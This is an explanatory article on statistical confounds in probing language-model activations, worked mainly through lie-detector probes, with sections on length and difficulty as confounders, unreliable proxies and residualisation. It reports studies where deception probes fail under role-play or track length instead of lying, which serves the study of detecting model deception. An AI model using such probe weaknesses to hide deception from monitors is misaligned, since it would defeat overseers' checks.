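# Controlling confounds in analyses of model internals: what can be achieved and what remains

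## What is a confound in an analysis of model internals, and what would perfect control mean?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Interpretability research studies how the network computes that prediction, and much of it looks for particular properties in the network's internal states, such as whether an answer is a lie, whether a prompt looks like a test, or whether a word is a noun. The evidence is usually an association between internal states and labels that people or other models have attached to the texts. A confounder can produce such an association on its own. It is a third variable that influences both quantities under study and so creates an association between them that is not the one claimed. In medical research, age is a familiar confounder because older people take more drugs and also fall ill more often. In research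 on model internals, the common confounders are features of text, such as length, wording and format.

### Activations, probes and directions

Virtually all modern language models share one architecture, the Transformer (Millière, *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, often of thousands of numbers, called the activation. In models that read from left to right, the activation at a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026).

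A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing with two functions. The first is the original model, which turns an input x into an activation h = f_l(x) at layer l. The second is a separate classifier, which researchers train afterwards to predict the property from h. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in h by a weight, add up the products and add a constant b, which gives the score s(h) = w·h + b. Logistic regression picks the weights that make the training labels most probable. The difference of means is a cruder method. For a probe that detects lies, it sets w to the average activation of the lies minus the average activation of the truths. With either method, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation is.

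Researchers mostly report a probe's success as AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses a standard method for lie probes, which records the activation at the last token of each response at every layer and fits a logistic regression for each layer. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that deception probes performed near chance in early layers, best in the middle of the network and slightly worse towards the end.

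### A lie probe and the length of answers

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers from a model, 500 lies and 500 truthful answers. Half of her questions call for a paragraph and half for a single sentence, and she tells the model to lie mostly on the paragraph questions. As a result, 450 of the lies are long, but only 50 of the truthful answers are.

Let T be 1 for a lie and 0 for a truth, let N be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let the activation be h = T·u + N·v, where u is a direction for lying and v a direction for length. Assume that u and v are perpendicular unit vectors and that there is no noise. The lies then average u + 0.9v and the truths 0.1v, so the difference of means is u + 0.8v, a mixture of the two directions instead of the u that the researcher wanted. An answer's score along this mixed direction is T + 0.8N, so a short truth scores 0, a long truth 0.8,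 a short lie 1 and a long lie 1.8. Every lie scores higher than every truth, so the AUROC is 1, even though lengthening a short truthful answer moves its score four fifths of the way to that of a short lie.

Now delete u, so that the activations carry no trace of lying at all. The difference of means becomes 0.8v and the score 0.8N. A random lie is long and a random truth short in 81% of pairs, and in another 18% the two tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is 0.90. A researcher who saw only this number would have what looks like a good lie detector. (She would be equally wrong to conclude from the discovery of the length problem that the model has no direction for lying. In the version with u it has one, and the probe is confounded all the same.)

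Both parts of this example also occur in real data. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and that response length alone is a strong detector of hallucinations, the confident false statements of language models. Length is also easy to find in activations. When *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) averaged activations over whole responses, the largest component of the variation tracked response length.

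Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, starts from the same algebra, in which a score T + αN ranks as perfectly as T alone for any α between 0 and 1, and then measures the mixture in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. One test uses restaurant reviews, with opinion of the service as the target property and opinion of the food as the unwanted one, correlated nine to one as in the toy example. On one of the models, rewriting only the remarks about food shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, although the probes had statistically equivalent AUROC. Another test used references to the writer ("I", "my"), which have no natural connection with a review's sentiment. When Klein resampled the training data to correlate the two, the probes picked up first-person wording as well. So a confound in probing can come solely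 from how someone assembled the probe's training set, without necessarily reflecting anything about language or the model.

### Confounders, mediators and common effects

Adjusting for length means comparing only answers of equal length, or doing the statistical equivalent. Whether to adjust depends on why length is associated with lying. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "influences". The claimed link, lie → activations, may or may not also exist.

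| Variable | Diagram | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length as confounder | lie ← length → activations | Yes |
| Length as mediator | lie → length → activations | No, if the claim concerns everything lying does to the activations |
| A judge's flag as common effect | lie → flag ← length → activations | No |

The toy example belongs in the top row. The answer length a question called for influenced both whether the researcher asked for a lie and the activations. Holding length fixed removes that link between the request to lie and the activations.

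Suppose instead that she had assigned lies at random and the model had made its lies longer by inventing detail. Length would then be a mediator, a variable through which lying has its effect, and adjusting for it would remove real signal. She could still reasonably adjust for length to test whether the activations carry information about lying beyond what length provides. But that is a narrower claim, and a null result for it would not refute the broader claim that the activations reflect lying.

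A common effect of two variables biases an analysis only when someone adjusts for it or selects on it. Suppose lying and length are unrelated, with a quarter of the answers in each combination, and a judge flags any answer that is a lie, long, or both. A researcher who keeps only the flagged answers drops the short truths. All the remaining truths are long, but only half of the lies are, so brevity now correlates with lying and a length direction will look like a lie direction. Any filter that keeps "clear" or "suspicious" cases can create the same problem.

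The table of token counts looks the same in all these situations, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data arose. A variable's role also depends on the question being asked. *The First Token Knows* (2026) studied a model's confidence at the first word of its answer, with the concern that confidence merely tracked answer length. Correctness was the confounder in that case, because wrong answers are both longer and less confident. Removing the linear effect of correctness changed the correlation between confidence and length for the model Llama from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another.

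Length can also be a by-product of the real confounder. In *Rift* (2026), the prompts that elicited lies were longer than the honest prompts because they contained role-play instructions. The researchers padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the token counts matched. The measure under study had been 49% higher for lies and was still 33% higher after the padding, so they concluded that the gap concerned deception and not length. The padding answers the objection about length, but only the lying prompts contained role-play instructions, so their conclusion about deception does not follow.

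### The rival explanations depend on the claim

The weakest claim is that a linear probe can predict the lie label from the activations, in data like these. That claim holds even if the probe succeeds by way of length. The success could still be luck, since someone who tries enough layers and directions will find one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights and found components of its activations that correlated "significantly" with the reviews' sentiment. Testing on fresh data and correcting for the number of attempts deal with this problem.

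Length becomes a rival explanation when the claim is that *lying* itself is decodable, rather than something that accompanies lying in the data set. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an equivalent example from grammar. A probe may predict whether a word is a noun or a verb from the word's identity, even if the model has no separate representation of grammatical category.

"The model computes the property" is a stronger claim, and comparing long and short answers cannot rule out a rival explanation. The words of the input may already reveal the property, in which case a probe will work well on any network that passes the words along, trained or not. Belinkov reports that studies with randomised networks find a good deal of decodable information in them. The natural comparison is therefore the same architecture with random weights, on the same texts.

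When the claim is that a model uses a property, the rival explanation is that the information is present in the activations but does not affect what the model does. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) documents such a case in small models trained on nested brackets. Nesting depth remained decodable on unfamiliar inputs, yet deleting the directions that carried it had almost no effect on behaviour. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction for the carried digit in addition problems. Setting the activation along that direction alone to the value typical of the opposite case was not enough to control the answer. As the paper rightly notes, the carry may still matter by some other route.

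### Perfect control, and four ways to miss it

Let A be the activations, T the target property and C the true confounders, all of them and at their true values. Control is perfect when, supposing the claimed link did not exist, A and T would be independent given C:

A ⊥ T | C

Any association that remains among cases with equal C must then come from the claimed link. In the toy example, C is length, so the researcher can compare lies with truths separately among long and short answers. The overall figures were similar with and without u, but the AUROC within each group is 1 if u is present and 0.5 if it is absent, because all answers in the group then receive the same score.

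A researcher can fall short of perfect control in several ways. She may not have thought of the confounder, and so may leave it out of the analysis entirely. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests for three suspected confounders of lie probes. On one model, a published probe passed all three tests almost perfectly. But when true and false answers were placed under the same role-play prompt, the probe ranked them mostly the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.171. The researchers infer that further confounders remain to be found.

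She may know the confounder but measure it badly, and adjusting for a poor measurement removes only part of its influence. She may measure it well but model it in the wrong form. If activations change steeply over the first few tokens of an answer and hardly at all after fifty, subtracting a linear fit on token count leaves the nonlinear part of the effect. Finally, the confounder may never vary independently of the target. If all 500 lies had been long and all 500 truths short, there would be no long truths to compare with long lies, and no analysis of those answers could separate the effect of length from that of lying.

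### Why control has to be selective

In principle, an analyst could control for every confounder, including forgotten ones, by holding the whole text fixed. The text is the model's entire input, so fixing it would also fix its length, topic, tone and every feature nobody has thought of.

Holding the entire input fixed would leave no association to measure. For a fixed model, the activation is a function of the input, A = f(X). Fixing X therefore fixes A, and a quantity that does not vary cannot be associated with anything. If the label T depends only on the text, it is fixed too. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) addresses a milder form of this problem in studies of how an attribute of a text affects a later outcome. Given the full text, the probability that it has the attribute is 0 or 1, so no two identical texts differ in it. The outcome in those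 studies, such as a reader's reaction, can still vary for a given text, whereas an activation cannot.

Information theory supports the same conclusion. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, consider the mutual information I(T; X), the amount by which knowing the text X reduces uncertainty about a property T. Computing the activations f(X) from the text cannot add information, so I(T; X) ≥ I(T; f(X)). If different texts always yield different activations, the text can in principle be recovered from the activations, so the two quantities are equal and the activations hold exactly as much information about any property as the text does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that this condition holds for current language models with probability one over their weights, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning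 Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds the caveat that real activations have finite precision. Activations differ from text in how accessible the information is. *Conditional probing* (2021) illustrates this with a code that assigns every sentence its own integer, which is as informative as a language model's representation of the sentence but far less useful.

So the analyst must declare which features of the text are nuisances, meaning features distinct from the target that she wants to hold fixed, and let the rest vary. "Perfect control" is always relative to that list. Each addition to the list removes a rival explanation but leaves fewer comparisons. Ten two-valued features already make 1,024 combinations, more than the toy data set has answers. The choice of nuisances also partly defines the target property. If liars typically invent detail, the analyst has to decide whether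 detail is a nuisance or part of lying. Klein met this problem with negation in product reviews. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but may also make the opinion stronger. Two language models checked the accepted edits and classified 12% to 22% of them as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as breaking the text.

Sampling weakens the argument a little. Models usually draw each word at random from a predicted distribution, so the same prompt can produce a lie on one run and a truth on the next. Comparing these runs holds the topic, instructions and rest of the prompt fixed, and still leaves a difference to study. But the responses can differ in other ways, such as length, and if the analyst fixes the response too, only a single activation remains. Activations from before the first sampled word are identical across runs, so they can't distinguish the lies from the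 truths. At most they can indicate how often the prompt leads to a lie.

In a comparison between models, the analyst can hold the entire text fixed. If an honest model and one trained to deceive process the same text and their activations differ, no feature of the text can explain the difference. But other differences between the models could, such as their training data, size or number of training steps. Belinkov notes that researchers rarely have the comparison they would want, with different architectures trained on the same data or one architecture trained on different data. A study of two models also has a sample size of two, however many texts it uses.

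### Where the error sits

Much of this is easier than in the human sciences. An epidemiologist cannot assign people an age, but an interpretability researcher can write whatever prompts she likes, including the long true statements that her data lacked. She can read every number in an activation with no error beyond rounding, whereas a brain scan gives a blurred, indirect signal. She can also repeat a run exactly, or change one word and run it again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly points out that researchers have full access to the system, can intervene on it freely, and can construct networks in which the effect is known to be absent.

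The error is in the descriptions of the text. Whether a statement is labeled a "lie" depends on the definition used. One common definition counts a statement as a lie if the speaker believes it to be false; von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant. If a model is told to play a convinced flat-earther and asserts that the Earth is flat, it is lying by their definition but arguably not by the first, although its words and activations are the same. Labels for nuisances have the same problem. Klein used two language models to judge whether an edit had changed the nuisance and left the target alone, and the judges agreed with each other only poorly to moderately. In a pilot they missed real changes in negation, so Klein replaced that part of their task with a word list. Token counts are exact, but tone, detail, topic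 and plausibility can't be counted in the same way, so the analyst has to adjust for somebody's rating of them.

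## Why does a measured proxy rarely capture the true confounder?

A rating of tone, detail or difficulty is a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for the confounder but captures only part of it. Residual confounding is the confounder's influence that remains after adjusting for the proxy.

Suppose the confounder in the lie-probe example with 1,000 answers is the difficulty of the question instead of the length of the answer. Of the 500 lies, 450 answer hard questions, compared with 50 of the 500 truths. The activations encode difficulty but not lying, and the unadjusted AUROC is 0.90 as before. The researcher uses a second language model to sort the questions into hard and easy, and it is right 90% of the time for both lies and truths. She then compares lies with truths inside each group. The AUROC inside each group is 0.74, whereas it would be 0.5 if the sorting were perfect.

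The group rated "hard" contains 410 lies, of which 405 answer questions that are actually hard, and 90 truths, of which only 45 do. Nearly all the easy questions misrated as hard have truthful answers, because easy questions mostly had truthful answers in the full dataset. Difficulty therefore still correlates with lying inside the group, and the same is true in the group rated "easy", with the counts of lies and truths reversed. Even a judge that is right 99% of the time would leave an AUROC of 0.54.

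Psychologists have long known this. Kahneman (1965), in *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable*, pointed out that matched groups, analysis of covariance and partial correlation all under-correct when the measure of the confounder is unreliable. Meehl (1970), in *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design*, complained that many researchers in the literature had missed this problem. Vanhove (2015), in *Controlling for confounding variables in correlational research*, suggests reading every claim to have controlled for a confound as a claim to have controlled for a *measure* of it.

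### How much of the confounding remains

Let x be the label and y a probe's score. Suppose that both depend on a confounder U and have no other connection, and let z be the proxy. With every variable scaled to mean 0 and variance 1,

x = aU + noise
y = bU + noise
z = √λ·U + noise

where the three noise terms are independent of U and of one another. Here a and b are the correlations of x and y with the confounder, and λ is the reliability of the proxy, the share of its variance that comes from U. The correlations between the measured variables follow directly: ab between x and y, a√λ between x and z, and b√λ between y and z.

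The partial correlation of x and y given z is their correlation after subtracting from each what a linear regression on z predicts. The textbook formula for it is

r(x,y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

and putting in the three correlations gives

r(x,y | z) = ab(1 − λ) / √((1 − a²λ)(1 − b²λ))

Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020) give an equivalent equation in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* and credit it to Kahneman. If a and b are not zero, the result is zero only when λ = 1. The numerator shows that adjustment removes a share λ of the spurious covariance and leaves 1 − λ. Adjustment also removes variance from x and y, which shrinks the denominator and makes the remaining covariance somewhat larger relative to the remaining variance.

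The table gives the results for a = b = 0.7. The AUROC column is a rough conversion that treats each correlation as one between a bell-shaped score and a label with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The last column gives the number of items needed for a standard test to find the leftover correlation "significant" (p < 0.05) half the time.

| Reliability of the proxy | Correlation left | Approximate AUROC | Items needed |
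|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | none suffices |

A proxy with a reliability of 0.4 removes only a quarter of the spurious correlation, and one with a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, removes two thirds.

### Why more data makes the false finding more certain

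A larger sample reduces chance error, but it also makes residual confounding easier to detect, because residual confounding is a real correlation in the data. With a proxy of reliability 0.95 and a sample of 10,000 items, the correlation left between x and y after controlling for the proxy would be statistically significant more than 99% of the time. That correlation is not zero, but it does not show that x and y are related apart from the confounder.

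Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with a simulation in which hot days increase both ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which are otherwise unrelated. Over 120 simulated days, sales and deaths correlate at 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature brings the correlation to −0.02. If the analyst instead adjusts for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, which is fairly typical of a single questionnaire item, the correlation is still 0.33 (p < 0.001), near the 0.37 in the table above. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, a spurious partial correlation appeared in 92% of the runs.

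They also calculated how often an analyst would wrongly find an independent link under other conditions. In each row below, the confounder accounts for the whole relationship, so a sound test would give a false positive 5% of the time.

| Sample size | Correlation of the confounder with predictor and outcome | Error rate at reliability 0.4 | Error rate at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
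| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate rises from row to row even though the confounding gets weaker, because the sample size grows faster than the confounding shrinks. The last row matters most for interpretability, where a data set of 30,000 prompts is easy to assemble and a nuisance variable that correlates at 0.2 with everything would not be surprising.

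Reporting an estimate instead of a test does not avoid the problem. In another of their examples, the true partial correlation is 0.01, the confounder correlates at 0.7 with both variables, and the reliabilities are 0.4. With samples of 100, the estimates average 0.22, and 95% of them lie between 0.02 and 0.40, which excludes the true value.

They also find that the error rate is highest when reliability is moderate, typically between 0.3 and 0.7, and falls back to 5% as reliability approaches 0. This happens because they give the predictor the same reliability as the proxy. Noise in the proxy weakens the control, which raises the error rate, but noise in the predictor weakens its correlation with the outcome, and a predictor that is nearly all noise has almost no correlation left. With a = b = 0.7 and a perfectly measured outcome, the leftover correlation is 0 at a reliability of 0, rises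 to about 0.22 at a reliability of roughly 0.4, and falls to 0 again at 1.

Interpretability researchers mostly lack this protection, because they read activations exactly and often assign the labels themselves. If only the proxy is noisy, the leftover correlation has no peak and keeps rising as the proxy gets worse. Simulations by Sorjonen and colleagues also found that a poor measure of the confounder did the most damage when the other two variables were measured well. With 500 cases and reliabilities of 0.8 for the predictor and outcome and 0.4 for the proxy, they estimate a false-positive rate of 78%.

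### How proxies fail in interpretability

The formula combines all of a proxy's flaws into a single number, but proxies fail for different reasons, and the remedies differ.

A language model's rating of a question's difficulty is a noisy measure of the true difficulty, and more elaborate scores are noisy too. For example, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trains probes to predict difficulty scores from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates how hard each problem is from the pattern of right and wrong answers to it. The error in these estimates makes the probes look slightly worse than they are. If a researcher instead uses the same scores to control for difficulty, the error leaves some confounding in place.

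Even an exact token count can be a noisy proxy. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains a probe to predict the length of a model's output and attributes much of the probe's error to sampling noise, since the same prompt can lead to a longer or shorter response. If the activations depend on how long the response was likely to be, its actual length is only a noisy proxy for that.

Averaging several ratings reduces noise. By the standard formula that Westfall and Yarkoni use, the average of six ratings with a reliability of 0.4 each has a reliability of 0.8, and reaching 0.95 would take about 29 ratings. But the formula holds only if the ratings' errors are independent, and repeated ratings from one language model will share that model's systematic errors, which averaging cannot remove.

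A proxy can be too coarse to capture the confounder. Researchers often control for length or position by sorting items into bins and comparing only within a bin, which leaves any variation inside each bin uncontrolled. For a quantity spread evenly over its range, k equal bins have a reliability of 1 − 1/k², which is 0.75 for two bins and 0.96 for five. For a bell-shaped quantity, a split at the median into "long" and "short" has a reliability of only 0.64, and in the example with a = b = 0.7 it would leave a correlation of 0.26 out of 0.49. Topic labels are also coarse. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its probe's partial correlation with difficulty stays positive after controlling for prompt length and topic, but problems that share a topic can still differ in many ways.

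Bins can also create an effect at their edges. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) studies how neurons respond to kinds of statement in program code, and standardises each reading against others from the same fifth of the prompt. To test whether length mattered, the researchers added padding before the statement. For the eight kinds of statement that seemed sensitive to length, the padding pushed the statement into a later fifth in 54% to 98% of prompts, so the padded and unpadded versions were standardised against different sets of readings. Using the original fifth for both versions lowered the index of length sensitivity by a median of 26%. The share of flagged cases then fell below 5% for two of the eight kinds but stayed above 5% for the other six, so the bins accounted for only some of the sensitivity.

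Narrower bins are the obvious remedy, but they leave less data and can change which cases remain. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which does not study model internals, compares two systems by having a language model choose between their answers. On computer-science questions, one system won 57.4% of all comparisons, 50.0% of those where the answers differed by at most 200 characters, and 44.8% of those where they differed by at most 50. The narrowest bin matches length most closely, but the paper notes that most answers in it are too short to differ much in structure. Even the 200-character estimate has a 95% interval from about 40% to 60%.

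A measurement can be exact and still incomplete, because it covers only one facet of the confounder. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trains probes to separate plausible claims about research methods from specious ones. The specious claims tended to be shorter, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.81 within subject areas. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that a linear regression associated with length, the probe's average AUROC across subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79. They conclude that the model represents methodological style beyond prompt length. The remaining AUROC does suggest that the probe uses much more than length, or at least more than the linear regression captured, but length is only one way in which the writing of the two sets of claims differs. Shorter claims may also be vaguer, or contain fewer numbers and technical terms, and removing length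 removes these differences only to the extent that they correlate with it.

A list of several features can also miss part of the confounder. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests whether activations reflect more than superficial complexity by removing what is linearly predictable from features of each problem's formal description. Any complexity that those features miss remains. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses activations from early in a response to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. Question difficulty is an obvious confounder. The activations added about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline with six features of the question and the model's own log-probabilities. Difficulty that the six features failed to capture could account for a gain of that size.

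The researcher therefore also compared responses to the same question, so that difficulty was identical within each pair. On 73 held-out pairs, question features and log-probabilities scored 52%, close to guessing, while a probe that also used the activations scored 69%. Difficulty cannot explain that gap, but the wording of the responses still could, because a classifier given only word frequencies from the same 48 tokens scored 75%.

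**Error that depends on the label.** So far the judge has made the same mistakes on lies as on truths. If the judge sees the answer along with the question, its mistakes may differ between the two, because a wrong answer can make a question look harder than it is. Suppose that lying and difficulty are unrelated, with 250 hard and 250 easy questions in each class, and that the activations again encode only difficulty. The unadjusted AUROC is 0.5. If the judge calls 20% of the easy questions hard when the answer is a lie, and 20% of the hard questions easy when the answer is true, the AUROC inside both rated groups becomes 0.42. The adjustment has created an association between the activations and lying, and more ratings of the same kind would not remove it. The researcher can avoid this by hiding the answers from the judge.

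A proxy can also mean different things in different parts of the data. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a score that is supposed to indicate social bias in attention heads, the components of a Transformer that move information between token positions. The researchers had predicted that the score would follow response length. Across four prompts for the same 60 questions, it correlated with length at −0.758, which appeared to confirm the prediction. But the prompts differed in wording as well as in average response length, which varied by a factor of about 38, so length largely indicated which prompt was used. Under a single prompt, where answers averaged ten tokens, the score's correlation with length was −0.025 and its correlation with the label for unfair answers was 0.690. Length therefore could not have produced the link with the label under that prompt, though it varied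 too little there to show whether larger differences in length would affect the score. Adjusting the pooled data for length would mostly have adjusted for the prompt.

### Does partial control at least move the estimate the right way?

In the linear model above, the leftover correlation falls steadily as λ rises for any a and b between 0 and 1, so a poor proxy is better than none and a better proxy is better still. Epidemiologists long assumed that the same was true for any binary confounder, as long as the proxy's errors were nondifferential, meaning that they depend on the true confounder and on nothing else in the analysis. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2012), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, called this claim "unproven but oft-cited". They proved it for cases without a qualitative interaction and gave a counterexample with one. In a qualitative interaction,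 the confounder raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other.

Adjusting for an imperfect proxy can make an estimate worse. In a variant of the toy example, 450 of the 500 lies and 150 of the 500 truths answer hard questions, and difficulty raises the probe's score by 1 among truths but lowers it by 1 among lies. The average scores for lies and truths are then biased by the same amount in the same direction, so the difference between them happens to be correct without adjustment. Adjusting for difficulty using labels from a judge that is right 90% of the time shrinks the two biases unequally, which introduces a small error of 0.06 into the difference.

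Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, give a broader condition under which such reversals cannot happen. It extends to confounders with any number of values. In terms of a lie probe with difficulty as the confounder, it has these parts:

- The proxy's errors depend on true difficulty alone.
- The average score rises with difficulty (or at least never falls) among lies and among truths.
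- The proportion of lies also moves in only one direction as difficulty increases.
- Higher values of the proxy go with higher true difficulty, overall and within each class.

The adjusted estimate then lies between the unadjusted one and the truth. Sorting the true values into ordered bins always satisfies the last requirement, and so does adding independent, normally distributed noise. But a data set can easily violate the requirements about direction. If a researcher elicited lies mainly on very easy and very hard questions, the proportion of lies would first fall and then rise with difficulty, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Zhang and Lee re-examined the published counterexamples for confounders split into two groups and found that every one violated a requirement about direction.

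This condition can be partly checked. If it holds, the proportion of lies must also rise with the proxy, and so must the average score within each class. If a plot shows either one rising and then falling, the guarantee is lost, though a steady rise does not prove that it holds. *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2020) gives a checkable condition for the two-valued case. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2021) shows cases where adjusting still brings the estimate closer to the truth even though the confounder has opposite effects in the two groups.

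The theorem has two limits that matter for probing. It concerns a single outcome, so it covers the score of an already trained probe but not the search for a direction among thousands of dimensions. With several confounders, it also requires them to be independent of one another, which length, detail and difficulty generally are not. Even when ordinary adjustment for a proxy moves the estimate closer to the truth, it cannot eliminate the bias completely, as *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) notes. Removing the rest requires outside knowledge of the proxy's error, or additional proxies.

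### When the proxy closely predicts the label

How much bias survives also depends on how tightly the label and the confounder go together. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, derive the relationship for linear regression. Let the score be y = βx + γU + noise, where β is the link that the researcher wants to estimate, and let the proxy be z = U + ε. If the proxy's error ε is unrelated to the label x, regressing y on x and z gives an estimate of β that is off by

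bias = γ · Var(ε) · k / (Var(x)(1 − R²))

Here k is the slope from a regression of the label on the proxy, and R² is the share of the label's variance that the proxy predicts. γ is the strength of the confounder's effect on the score, and Var(ε) measures how poor the proxy is. The remaining factor depends only on the label and the proxy, and it grows as the slope gets steeper and as the proxy leaves less of the label's variance unexplained.

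Dalal and colleagues simulate two studies with equally good proxies and equally strong confounders. In the first, the variable of interest is almost a copy of the confounder, while in the second it is only loosely related. The estimated slope is 3.48 in the first study, where the true value is 2.4, and 3.32 in the second, where the true value is 3. The standard errors are nearly the same, and so are the results of a standard sensitivity analysis, so a researcher would not be able to tell from the usual regression output which estimate is worse.

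They describe the larger bias as amplified in comparison with the study where the link is looser. Adjusting did no harm in either study. In the loosely related study, it reduces the expected bias from 1.12 to 0.29. In the other, the expected bias is about 1.00 with or without adjustment. This is because the variable of interest was itself a better measure of the confounder than the proxy was, so the regression attributed the confounder's effect to that variable.

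The toy data at the start of this section have a mild form of the same problem. The lie label matched the difficulty of the question in 90% of the answers, exactly as often as the judge's rating did. Adjusting for the rating lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.74, which is 40% of the way to 0.5. If only 300 of the lies and 200 of the truths had been answers to hard questions, adjusting for the same judge's rating would have lowered it from 0.60 to 0.54, more than 60% of the way. If the researcher had chosen questions that made the link between lying and difficulty weaker, there would have been less confounding to remove, and the same judge's rating would have removed a larger share of it.

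If the judge's errors do depend on the label, the numerator of the formula becomes γ(Var(ε)·k − Cov(x, ε)), where the covariance measures how far the judge overrates difficulty for lies. A large enough covariance turns under-correction into over-correction, as in the example where the AUROC fell to 0.42. The researcher can calculate k and R² from her data before she adjusts anything, but she can't calculate the proxy's error or its covariance with the label without the true difficulty, which the proxy was meant to replace.

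## If the confounder is measured well, does residualisation remove it?

A researcher can measure a confounder such as answer length exactly. She will usually adjust for it by residualising, which means regressing a variable on the confounder, subtracting the predicted values and analysing the remainder. In the data used to fit the regression, the remainder has no linear association with the confounder. It can still have a nonlinear association there, and either kind in other data.

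### Residualising a score

In the first lie-probe example, 90% of the lies were long but only 10% of the truths, and each answer had the score s = T + 0.8N (T is 1 for a lie, N is 1 for a long answer). The researcher residualises the score on length in three steps:

1. She fits the line a + bN to the scores by least squares, which gives b = Cov(s, N)/Var(N) = 1.6 and a = 0.1.
2. She subtracts the fitted value from each score, which leaves r = s − 0.1 − 1.6N.
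3. She compares lies with truths on r instead of s.

Regressing the score on length alone gives a slope of 1.6, although length adds only 0.8 to the score. Most long answers are lies, so the slope also includes much of the effect of lying. After subtracting the fitted values, lies score only 0.36 higher than truths on average, whereas the effect of lying at a fixed length is 1.

She can avoid this shrinkage by residualising the label too. The remainder of the label is T − 0.1 − 0.8N, and regressing the remainder of the score on it gives a slope of exactly 1. She would get the same slope by entering lying and length in a single regression:

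s = α + βT + γN + e

The two procedures always give the same β, a result known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Least squares makes e uncorrelated with both T and N. Residualising every term on N therefore removes α and γN, leaves e unchanged, and turns the equation into r_s = β·r_T + e. The theorem holds for any number of confounders.

When a researcher residualises only the score, the difference between the classes shrinks by a factor of 1 − R², where R² is the share of the label's variance that the confounder predicts (0.64 here). Several of the studies below residualise only one side, which makes a real link look weaker than it is if the linear model holds.

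### Residualising a whole activation vector

For a whole activation vector, the researcher runs the same regression once for each coordinate. Let A be a matrix with one row per answer and one column per coordinate, and let X hold a column of ones and a column for each confounder. Then

B̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀA
R = A − XB̂

and XᵀR = 0. Every column of R is uncorrelated with every confounder, and so is any weighted sum of the columns, which is what a linear probe computes.

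In the toy example, the activation is T·u + N·v. Residualising it on length leaves (T − 0.8N − 0.1)·u. This removes the length direction v completely, and the difference of means now points along u, the direction for lying. If the activations don't represent lying, nothing remains. The method works here because length affects the activations linearly.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, used this method on three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved mathematics problems and then judged its own solutions, and a probe predicted from the activations during judging whether a solution was correct. To check that the probe did not merely respond to how a solution looked, they residualised the activations on seven surface features: the numbers of characters, words, lines, digits and arithmetic symbols, the presence of an answer marker, and the size of the numerical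 answer. They describe this as a limited control because it may leave nonlinear or unmeasured cues and may remove useful information that correlates with the seven features.

### What a correlation of zero leaves behind

Suppose a confounder C is −1 for short answers, 0 for medium ones and 1 for long ones, all equally common, and an activation equals C². The averages of C and C³ are both 0, so the covariance between C and the activation is E[C³] − E[C]·E[C²] = 0. The fitted slope is therefore 0, and residualisation subtracts only the mean activation, 2/3. This leaves medium answers at −2/3 and short and long answers at 1/3, so a threshold at 0 still separates medium answers from the rest perfectly.

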